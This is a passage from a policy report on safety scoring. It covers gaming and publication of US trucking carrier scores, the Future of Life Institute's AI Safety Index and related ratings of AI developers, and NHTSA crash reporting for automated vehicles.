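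Inspectors have also changed their rules. To order a driver off the road for a false entry, they used to have to prove that an accurate log would have shown the driver over the hours limit at the time of the inspection. That is hard when someone has rewritten entire days, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering*. Since April 1, 2026, verified tampering has been enough to order a driver off the road for 10 hours, Transport Topics reports, but inspectors still have to detect it.

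None of these figures measures how common false logs are. FMCSA counts devices rather than trucks, and it can remove a device from the list for technical faults as well as fraud. A rise in revocations may mean more cheating or more enforcement.

### Better logs without fewer crashes

Even accurate logs may not make a carrier safer. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examines what happened when electronic logs became compulsory. The most serious driving-hours violations fell by roughly 36 percent soon after the change and by more than half once FMCSA enforced it strictly (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?*, EHS Today, 2019). But crashes among small carriers rose, by 11.6 percent for owners who drive a single truck and by 9 percent for carriers with two to 20 trucks (Lockridge, *ELD Mandate*, 2022).

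Speeding also increased. A driver who can no longer hide an extra hour at the wheel has a reason to cover the same distance faster. Unlike drivers who falsify their logs, these drivers did obey the driving-hours rules more often, though undetected tampering could account for some of the apparent improvement. They seem to have replaced violations that the new devices recorded with speeding, which an officer had to catch.

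SMS can detect some of this because speeding counts in another category. But a carrier's Hours-of-Service percentile could improve while its trucks became more dangerous, and speeding was one of only two violations that predicted crashes in all of GAO's models. Anyone who adds a measure to a safety score should therefore check whether harm declines, not only whether the violations covered by the measure decline.

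### Forged evidence in disputes

A carrier could also try to remove a genuine violation with false documents. For example, it could send DataQs a forged lease to make it look as if another company was operating the truck. This would help a small carrier most, because with a single violation removed it might no longer have a percentile, or any alert based on it.

The Kansas Highway Patrol's warning about false documents was a prediction about the 2026 reform, so it doesn't show how common forgery is. The share of requests that succeed doesn't show this either, because a successful forgery looks the same in the statistics as a genuine correction. States could catch some forgeries by contacting the company named in the lease before they move a violation to its record, since that company would have a strong reason to object.

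### What carriers do when they expect an inspection

Inspectors hold an annual blitz called International Roadcheck and announce it months ahead. *How do trucking companies respond to announced versus unannounced safety crackdowns?* (Balthrop and Scott, 2023) used nearly 10 million inspections to compare announced blitzes with surprise ones. It found that 14 to 16 percent of single-truck carriers stay home during announced blitzes, according to Walton College's *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz*. An earlier draft of the paper put the drop at around 5 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Carriers with old equipment also tend to stop operating until the blitz is over.

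Trucknews' *Announced truck inspection blitzes make lasting gains, researchers say* reports that large firms respond to announced blitzes by improving, and that the improvement lasts for weeks. The gain is small, with the draft paper finding 1.8 percent fewer vehicle violations in the month before and after the blitz, according to FreightWaves. Still, replacing worn brakes before a blitz makes a truck safer, even if the company only does it to protect its score, whereas parking the truck for a few days and then sending it out unrepaired only avoids a violation.

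Drivers also seem to relax once an inspection is over. In *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?*, Liang (2023) linked the inspection and crash records of more than 23 million trucks from 1996 to 2018 and compared each truck's crash rate just before and after an inspection. The rate rose by 44.6 percent, from 6.37 to 9.21 crashes per 100,000 trucks, and stayed higher for at least two weeks. Liang estimates that the increase adds 1,803 crashes a year.

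The likely reason is that inspectors try not to check the same truck twice. A truck that passes a thorough inspection can get a sticker that exempts it from another one for three months. Liang found more crashes that involved only the truck, and more linked to reckless driving or poor maintenance, which fits the idea that drivers take less care when they don't expect another check. Liang found no rise in crashes in the 14 days before an inspection. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that inspected trucks crash more because they are on the road rather than parked, since that should raise the crash rate just before an inspection too.

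The two studies are compatible, although they seem to give opposite advice. Balthrop and Scott found that surprise blitzes changed nothing, while Liang found that crashes rose less after inspections, or even fell, in states with less predictable schedules. A carrier cannot prepare for a single surprise blitz, but it can respond to a permanent risk of inspection on any day.

Roadcheck's organizers announce its dates and its focus, which in one year was wheels, rims, hubs and tires. Large firms could use the focus to decide what to repair, but a carrier that wants to avoid inspection needs only the dates. A regulator of trucks or AI deployers could therefore publish what it will check and keep the dates secret. Neither study tested that combination, but a trucking regulator could try it in a few states and compare the crash rates.

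## What happened when the trucking scores were published

FMCSA built SMS to decide where to send its investigators, but in December 2010 it also put most of the percentiles on a public website. Shippers and freight brokers began using them to choose carriers, and groups representing small carriers went to court. Five years later, Congress removed freight carriers' percentiles from public view. Demand for safety scores continued, and a Supreme Court ruling in May 2026 will probably increase it.

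### From inspection tool to market signal

According to the National Academies, FMCSA published carriers' measures and percentiles in five of the seven BASICs between 2010 and 2015. The exceptions were the Crash Indicator and Hazardous Materials Compliance.

FMCSA originally planned to label carriers over a threshold "marginal" or "deficient". Three trade associations asked a federal appeals court to postpone publication, arguing that FMCSA was creating an unofficial safety rating without the public process that federal law requires for new rules. The court declined to block the release, and the percentiles went online on December 13 with the milder label "Alert". This history comes from *Settlement on CSA* (2011) by ASECTT, an alliance of shippers, carriers and brokers. ASECTT opposed using the scores in hiring, so its account is partisan.

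At first, only about 97,000 of half a million carriers had enough data to be ranked, and 57 percent of those had at least one alert. A shipper who refused to hire any carrier with an alert would have ruled out about 55,000 companies, but could still have hired any of the roughly 400,000 unranked ones, including some that inspectors had hardly ever seen.

ASECTT reports that some shippers and brokers wrote contracts that let them drop a carrier whose scores went over a threshold. It also cites a finding about 55 percent of shippers, saying in one place that they would not use a carrier with poor scores under any circumstances and in another that they merely thought the scores should play a part in the choice. The figure is good evidence that shippers were paying attention to the scores, but it can't show how many carriers lost work.

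Brokers also worried about being sued. If a truck injured someone, the victim's lawyer could argue that the broker should have known from the carrier's percentile not to hire it.

### Two lawsuits, and no ruling on accuracy

The three associations settled with FMCSA in March 2011. The percentiles stayed online, but FMCSA replaced the orange "Alert" with a gold triangle containing an exclamation mark. It also posted a new disclaimer that the symbol was not a safety rating and that a carrier could legally operate unless FMCSA had rated it unsatisfactory or ordered it off the road. The associations' lawyer, Henry Seaton, said the settlement made clear that shippers and brokers did not have to second-guess FMCSA's decisions about who was fit to operate.

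That was too optimistic. Mark Burroughs of the Transportation Intermediaries Association, which represents brokers, later told the National Academies that state courts interpreted the disclaimer in different ways. Injured people were still suing shippers and brokers for choosing the wrong carrier.

ASECTT brought a second case after FMCSA posted slides in May 2012 about how shippers and brokers could use its safety data. ASECTT's president said FMCSA was making these businesses judge carriers' fitness themselves, under threat of liability. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed the case in June 2014. Chief Judge Merrick Garland's opinion rejected ASECTT's claim that the slides were an "astonishing" change of policy, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Appeals Court Rejects Broker Suit Against CSA* (2014). The court found that the slides only explained a system FMCSA had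 introduced in 2010, and that ASECTT had missed the 60-day deadline for challenging that system, according to Justia's *Alliance for Safe, Efficient and Competitive Truck Transp., et al. v. FMCSA* (2014).

Neither case settled whether the percentiles were accurate enough to publish. Opponents of publication did better in Congress.

### The arguments for and against publication

The main argument for publication is that it puts commercial pressure on far more unsafe carriers than FMCSA has time to investigate. It also helps shippers, who can easily compare prices but have trouble telling which carriers maintain their brakes. Without published scores, a carrier that spends money on maintenance may get no credit for it. Two representatives of the Central Analysis Bureau told the National Academies that the percentiles gave insurers, brokers and shippers a common language for discussing risk.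 John Lannen of the Truck Safety Coalition said SMS had improved the industry's safety culture.

The main argument against publishing the percentiles is that they were unreliable for small companies, as GAO had found. A safe carrier that a shipper rejects may not know that its percentile was the reason, so it has nothing to appeal. FMCSA could have answered much of this objection by publishing only percentiles based on plenty of data.

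William Voss told the National Academies that publication might discourage carriers from working together on safety, as companies in other transportation industries do. Percentiles make this worse, because a carrier that teaches a rival how to prevent speeding may fall behind it in the ranking. A score measured against a fixed standard would not penalize cooperation this way.

### What Congress hid and what it left

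The Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act became law on December 4, 2015. Its text, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, bars FMCSA from showing the public a freight carrier's percentiles or alerts. Inspection results, violations, out-of-service rates and absolute measures must stay public.

FMCSA also took down the measures while it rebuilt the website, then restored them. Overdrive's *Altered CSA Safety Measurement System back in the public eye* (2016) reports that the new site still listed each crash, whether or not the carrier was at fault.

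In the earlier example, a carrier with five trucks and a carrier with 100 both had an Unsafe Driving measure of 9. Shippers can still look up both figures, but they can no longer see whether 9 is good or bad for a carrier of either size. They may also conclude that the two carriers are equally safe, although FMCSA would never rank one against the other. The measures, the inspection records and FMCSA's method are all public, so a data company could probably estimate the missing percentiles fairly closely, and the law mostly withheld them from people who lacked the time or skill to do the same.

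Bus companies' percentiles and alerts are still public. The FAST Act allows FMCSA to publish its analysis of "motorcoach operators" with a disclaimer that Congress copied almost word for word from the 2011 settlement. The act doesn't explain the exception, but Congress may have thought that passengers deserved more information because they risk their lives, whereas a shipper mainly risks its goods. Accuracy is unlikely to be the reason, because a small bus company can have as little data as a small trucking company. People in the bus industry also doubted the scores. Krapf (2018) referred to the program's "inadequacies and inaccuracies" in testimony to a House committee.

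FMCSA can publish freight carriers' percentiles again if the Department of Transportation's inspector general certifies that the agency has met several conditions. It must address any deficiencies the National Academies identified, carry out a plan to correct them, and deal satisfactorily with the problems GAO reported in 2014. It must also have started giving carriers credit for measures such as installing advanced safety equipment.

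In November 2024, almost nine years after the law passed, FMCSA reported that the percentiles were still hidden. FMCSA rejected GAO's stricter data minimum and decided against the statistical model that the National Academies recommended, so to make the percentiles public again, it would have to persuade the inspector general that it had solved the same problems in another way.

### Whether publication reduced crashes

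Congress asked the National Academies how publishing the scores had affected crashes and the removal of unsafe carriers from the industry. The Academies gave no estimate and said they were "unable to recommend" whether the percentiles should be public. They wanted FMCSA to study how well the percentiles separate safe carriers from unsafe ones. They also said that understanding the consequences of publication would take a formal evaluation, in which FMCSA released parts of the scores at random or in some other controlled way.

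Comparing national crash figures before and after 2010 would not show whether publishing the scores reduced crashes. ASECTT notes that deaths in crashes involving regulated trucks and buses fell by 20 percent in 2009, the year before SMS percentiles went online. If FMCSA had published the percentiles a year or two earlier, people might have credited them with that drop. FMCSA also changed its scoring method and its interventions at about the same time as it published the percentiles, and most of the old SafeStat scores had been public too.

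The removal in 2015 is a better opportunity, because FMCSA kept calculating the percentiles after it hid them. A researcher could compare carriers just over a threshold with carriers just under it. Before December 2015, carriers just over the threshold had a public warning symbol and extra attention from FMCSA. Afterwards they had only the attention. If the symbol made carriers drive more safely, those just over the threshold should have improved less after its removal, relative to those just under it. The researcher would need to count crashes per mile, because a carrier that loses customers drives less and so has fewer crashes without becoming safer.

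An experiment would be more convincing but hard to run. If FMCSA published percentiles for a random half of carriers, shippers might move their business to the other half, so the experiment would affect both groups. Publishing percentiles only for some regions or types of freight might reduce this problem.

### The attempt to decide fitness from the same data

In January 2016, the month after Congress hid the percentiles, FMCSA proposed to use roadside data to declare carriers unfit. The FAST Act prohibits the use of percentiles and alerts for this purpose until the inspector general certifies that FMCSA has met the conditions. FMCSA answered in its *SFD Compliance With the FAST Act FAQs* that the proposal relied on the absolute measure instead. A carrier would fail if its measure reached a fixed limit, which FMCSA could change only through a new regulation. Overdrive's *So does FMCSA’s safety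 rating rule in fact violate Congressional directive?* quotes the agency's head, Scott Darling, giving a senator much the same answer.

FMCSA had a good legal argument, because the act treats measures and percentiles differently. A fixed limit is also fairer than a percentile in one respect, since a carrier could not fail just because its competitors had improved. But a percentile only ranks the measures, and the measures themselves are affected by missing inspection reports, differences between states and violations recorded against the wrong company. The proposal would have kept those errors and given them much more serious consequences.

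In February 2017, Overdrive reported that a large group of industry associations had asked the Department of Transportation to abandon the proposal as premature. The group included both the American Trucking Associations and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their trucks. FMCSA withdrew the proposal that year.

FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* lists safety fitness determinations among the subjects on which FMCSA might still propose changes. It quotes Sue Lawless, a former senior FMCSA official, as saying the agency had 41 items on its agenda and would have to choose among them.

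### Private ratings

Private companies were already selling score-monitoring services to brokers in early 2011, when the percentiles were public and free. Hiding the percentiles gave such companies something more valuable to sell. But FleetOwner reports that the official SMS scores still affect carriers' insurance rates and relations with clients.

Some newer products do not depend on government records. On September 2, 2026, Cambridge Mobile Telematics launched a product that helps freight brokers assess carriers by their recent driving behavior, according to FleetOwner's *CMT launches Freight Safety Intelligence to improve carrier selection* (2026). Telematics is the collection of data from moving vehicles, typically measurements such as speed and hard braking.

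This approach could solve the biggest problem with SMS. Inspectors may check an owner's only truck three times in two years, but the truck is on the road most days, so a telematics company could collect plenty of data about even the smallest carrier. It could also record the miles driven rather than rely on the carrier's own figure. A test like the one GAO ran on SMS could show whether the resulting scores predict crashes.

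Private ratings can also leave carriers with less protection. DataQs corrects government records, but a private company that copied a mistaken violation may keep using it after a state removes it. A carrier that disputes a telematics score has no state agency to review it. Taking a score off a government website does not help carriers much if their customers then buy one that is harder to challenge.

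### A broker's liability for choosing an unsafe carrier

About 28,000 brokers arrange transportation for roughly a third of US freight, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). One of them, C.H. Robinson, hired Caribe Transport to carry plastic pots through Illinois. Caribe's driver veered off course and hit Shawn Montgomery's truck, which was stopped at the side of the road. Montgomery lost a leg.

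Montgomery sued the broker, C.H. Robinson, as well as the carrier, Caribe. FMCSA had rated Caribe "conditional", allegedly because of deficiencies including its driver qualifications, driver hours, maintenance and crash rate. Montgomery argued that C.H. Robinson should have known from this rating that Caribe was likely to injure someone.

Lower courts threw out the claim against the broker because a 1994 law overrides state laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking companies and brokers. The law makes an exception for states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles", and federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether that exception covered a broker's choice of carrier. On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it did. C.H. Robinson is a defendant again, but no court has yet decided whether it was negligent.

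The ruling suggests that a broker can be liable for hiring a carrier even if FMCSA allows that carrier to operate. A conditional rating does not take a carrier off the road, but Montgomery can still argue that hiring Caribe was careless. The case involved an official rating rather than an SMS percentile, so the ruling doesn't establish that a broker must check percentiles or that a bad percentile proves negligence.

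Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, wrote separately that brokers should be able to defend themselves if they acted reasonably and used reputable carriers. He acknowledged that brokers may often be poorly placed to judge carriers' safety and can face large legal and insurance costs even when they win. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, recommends that brokers adopt a reasonable policy for selecting carriers and document how they vet them. But the Court did not define reasonable care. TrueNorth's *Supreme Court showdown*, from an insurance broker, observes that insurers' expectations already serve as an informal standard.

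Many carriers have never had an official rating, so brokers will also have to use inspection records, the public measures or private ratings. Buying a rating is also risky, because if a broker ignores a bad one, the victim's lawyer can use it as evidence. The easiest defense may be to avoid carriers with short records. Small carriers, which could lose work over three bad inspections under the published percentiles, would then lose it for having too little data.

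## The AI Safety Index: grading developers on their practices

Freight brokers can check a carrier's safety in government inspection records, but AI developers don't undergo comparable inspections, so outsiders rely on private report cards. One of the broadest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine developers from A+ to F. Its fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July. The index is closer to an audit-based score than an incident-based one, but the graders work from documents and never visit the companies.

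### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, which they sort into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Highest grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | C+ | 4 |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use | B- | 2 |
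| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published policies for managing catastrophic risks | B- | 2 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | B | 4 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary pledges, position on AI laws | B+ | 0 |

For this edition, staff gathered company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results up to June 3, 2026. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey on subjects that companies usually publish little about, such as whistleblower policies and outside testing.

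Seven reviewers, most of them professors, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain, though not every reviewer covered every domain. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters, rather than following a formula. The standards are absolute, so a developer's grade does not fall just because its rivals improve, the way a carrier's percentile can.

The institute converts the letter grades to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, and a plus or minus changes the number by about 0.3). It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight, so Information Sharing counts as much as Current Harms.

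### The results, and how they are rounded

The fourth column below shows the letter closest to each company's average.

| Company | Average | Official grade | Closest grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | No |
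| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The institute appears to round down, giving each company the highest letter that its average fully reaches. A B- is worth 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 becomes a C+. Rounding to the closest letter would raise six of the nine grades, and only Mistral would fail. The headline of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) therefore depends on rounding down. Rounding down is legitimate, but the institute doesn't do it consistently. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in its scorecard but a C+ in its text.

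Small gaps between companies mean very little. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall average across the six domains would rise by 1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6 = 0.024. That is enough to lift OpenAI to an official C+, or to put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai. Large gaps are much more reliable. Meta's grades would have to rise by an average of 1.3 letters across all six domains for it to catch Anthropic.

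### How far the reviewers agree

The institute keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how much the reviewers agree. A domain average of C could come from three reviewers who each gave a C, or from three who gave an A, a C and an F. The second average would be far less certain, but the scorecard would look the same. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers.

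In their written comments on governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. One reviewer could treat the lack of evidence as a failure and another as mildly reassuring, and the average of their grades would not show the disagreement.

High agreement among reviewers would not prove that the grades are right, either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. People with similar views may agree and still be too harsh or too lenient. Two of the indicators concern the institute's own activities. One records whether a company answered the institute's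 survey. The other records whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement, listed among the institute's projects, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence.

### Do other ratings rank the companies alike?

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates only the companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria with fixed weights. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so the low scores partly reflect companies' failure to adopt practices that others already use.

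The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates companies only on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including training data, energy use and risk testing. The table compares the three ratings for the eight companies that appear in the AI Safety Index and at least one of the other two.

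| Company | AI Safety Index: rank among the eight | SaferAI score | Transparency Index: rank among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 34% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 33% | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 20% | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 21% | 5 |
| Alibaba | 5 | Not rated | 6 |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | Not rated | 4 |
| Mistral | 8 | Not rated | 7 |

SaferAI and the AI Safety Index rank the five companies they both cover in the same order, except that SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes specific threats in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases that leave the company free to decide later. AI Lab Watch, another rating they cite, covers a wider range of practices and gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

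This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, although its own reviewers did the grading. The two ratings also covered different versions of Anthropic's framework. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with one that weakened its promise to pause development.

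The Transparency Index is more independent of the AI Safety Index, but the two agree fairly well. The correlation between their rankings of the eight companies is 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order, and they differ most on DeepSeek. A rating of disclosure alone therefore comes close to reproducing the safety grades. Perhaps careful companies also tend to be open, or perhaps the safety grades largely measure openness.

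### Disclosure and safety

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. But this pattern doesn't show how much answering helps, because a company with good practices has more reason to describe them.

The institute uses public evidence to grade a company that doesn't answer its survey, but not answering can lower the company's grade in two ways. The first is direct, since answering is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally and gave an A for answering and an F for not answering, then answering would add 4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 = 0.07 points to the overall score. Adding that to xAI's 0.65 would turn its F into a D-. Reviewers choose their own weights, so the real effect is unknown.

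The other drawback is that reviewers have less to give credit for. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, for instance, though reviewers could partly assess Meta and Google DeepMind from survey answers and related documents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. SaferAI has the same problem. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, despite promising in its framework to share such results. Their scores are based on the promise and don't measure whether xAI kept it.

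Candor can also hurt a company. OpenAI was the only developer to explain how outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before using a model widely internally. Developers that did not disclose their timing avoided that criticism.

The index does take some account of conduct. Reviewers gave xAI an F for Current Harms after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexualized images of others, including minors. They thought Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. These checks make the index harder to game than a count of published policies. But Z.ai and Mistral got some credit for signing safety pledges, even though neither had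 published the framework that one of the pledges requires.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies like itself that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The criticism is fair for at least one indicator, which covers whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model. That is very hard to do once customers have their own copy. But Mistral has not published a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and releasing open models doesn't prevent it from doing so.

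### Correcting a mistake

The grading sheets and survey answers are public, so a developer can see most of the evidence behind its grade. It is less clear what the developer can do about an error. The developer can supply facts through the survey before grading starts, but the published method does not include a chance to check the finished sheets. Staff sent the sheets to the reviewers on June 3, the last day of evidence collection, which left practically no time for developers to check them first.

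After publication, the Future of Life Institute gives an email address for "feedback and corrections", but it sets no deadline for a reply and offers no independent review. If staff had missed a company's whistleblower policy, the company could point this out, but only the reviewers could say how much the policy should change its grade, and they might disagree. The index is therefore only partly contestable under the definition used for trucking.

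The other two ratings do better. In 2023, the first Transparency Index sent companies their scores and let them contest the scores before publication, according to Wan and colleagues. SaferAI publishes its weights, along with a score, a supporting quotation and a reason for each of its 780 judgments, so a developer that disputes a judgment can calculate exactly how a correction would change its total. SaferAI discloses a possible conflict of interest of its own, having helped to write the framework of G42, the company it ranks third.

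### Why nobody has tested the grades against later harm

GAO tested the trucking scores against crashes, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Lawsuits, security breaches and cases of misuse are candidates, though a fair test would have to divide their number by each company's exposure, which developers rarely publish in full.

Even with good data, nine companies are a very small sample. If the grades were unrelated to later harm, chance would still produce a moderate correlation fairly often. A rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

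Nobody wants to find out which developers are careless by waiting for the catastrophes that concern the reviewers most. A few years without a disaster would also be weak evidence that a developer is careful, just as a few years without an injury crash are weak evidence that a one-truck carrier is safe. For these risks, reviewers may only be able to judge a company's precautions, and it is an open question whether they know which precautions work.

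Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in both Risk Assessment and Current Harms, as one would expect if good testing prevented harm. But Meta did better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in Risk Assessment (D+ against F) and worse in Current Harms (D- against C-). This comparison doesn't test whether Risk Assessment grades predict harm, because the same panel gave both sets of grades at the same time. A better test would compare one edition's grades with incidents that happened after it. eWeek cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

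### Whether the grades change companies' behavior

The Future of Life Institute says the index judges practices and makes them easy to compare, creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It does not present the grades as forecasts. On that view, a grade is useful if it leads a company to improve, even if nobody can show that it predicts harm. But pressure is only beneficial if it pushes companies towards practices that make AI safer, so the grades still need validation.

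Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing companies' internal discussions and that more than half of them now take part, after showing hardly any interest at first. But participation has not grown lately. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine did in 2026. xAI, which had answered before, did not answer in 2026.

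The grades give little sign of improvement. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's grade rose, while four fell and three stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new. Meta published a more detailed framework, but the index may not have prompted this, since other developers did the same as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, so any pressure from the index to keep those promises was weaker than the pressure of competition.

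The Transparency Index provides clearer evidence that a rating can change what companies do. For its second edition, in 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 to 58. It then fell to about 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers had made several indicators stricter. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74 percent.

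Ratings can therefore get developers to publish more, at least for a while. But disclosing an energy figure is much easier for a company than delaying a model, and neither index has shown that a low grade made a developer delay one.

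## Crash reports from automated vehicles

A regulator does collect records of harm for one kind of deployed AI. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or help a person drive. The reports help NHTSA find defects, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies because they don't include mileage and depend on what each company detects and writes down.

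### Who must report, and how fast

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order binds only the companies it names. There were 106 of them in May 2026, including carmakers, software suppliers and operators of self-driving taxis. Private owners don't have to report anything.

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road the whole time. A crash is reportable if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company must still report a crash if the software handed control to a person just before impact.

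| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | Someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or a vehicle needs towing | The same, except towing |
| 15th of the next month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | None |

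The deadline runs from when the company first hears of the crash, even if it hears through a news story or a lawsuit and has not checked the facts. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

These rules are looser than the earlier ones. Before June 16, 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor. They also had to file a report in months when nothing had happened, and several companies often reported the same crash. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline partly because its staff often did not follow up for several days, according to its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). The nonprofit Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new rules left out some crashes and did little about companies that underreport. Because the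 reporting threshold changed, a drop in reports after June 2025 would not show that the vehicles had become safer.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. Without that regulation, the order expires in April 2028.

### Why the counts cannot rank companies

Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year over the next three years. That is nearly six times the recent figure, presumably because fleets are growing. NHTSA also expects about 3,704 reports a year for Level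 2 systems.

Even the total number of crashes depends on which reports an analyst counts. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) started with 3,773 reports on automated driving systems, running to August 2026. Removing repeat reports, crashes in parking lots, cases where the system was off and other irrelevant records left 2,450 separate crashes.

The reports also give no measure of exposure, because the order does not require companies to report mileage or fleet size. Partly for this reason, NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* advises readers to "use caution when attempting to compare crash data between entities".

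Differences in detection make the problem worse. A robotaxi can transmit data about a crash almost immediately, but the maker of a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, and one learns of 95 and the other of 40. The first looks more than twice as dangerous because its cars report more of their crashes. A company must send an update if it receives new information about a serious crash, but it does not have to look for any.

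Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the vehicle was in the conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders can't tell whether a new version crashes more than the old one without the software version, and they often can't judge how serious the crash was or what the vehicle did without the written account.

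The parts that companies do publish are not always comparable either. When no human is driving, Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, enters "None" as the type of driver, but its former rival Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "None" in the 2021–2024 crashes returns 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other companies. Towing is also a misleading sign of damage, because operators tow a vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did, although automated vehicles are usually the ones hit.

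NHTSA accepts that the data are unsuitable for ranking companies. In May 2026 it described the order as an early-warning system that was not designed to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It declined to require companies to report mileage or near misses, because that would increase their paperwork and change the order's purpose. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

Raw crash counts can be good enough for choosing whom to investigate. NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, including some in which the vehicles had changed lanes into other traffic. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to fix the software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride said its crashes had been falling relative to its mileage, which outsiders cannot check from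 the federal reports. But the investigators did not need a crash rate to see a pattern in how the vehicles changed lanes.

### Crashes per mile, compared with human drivers

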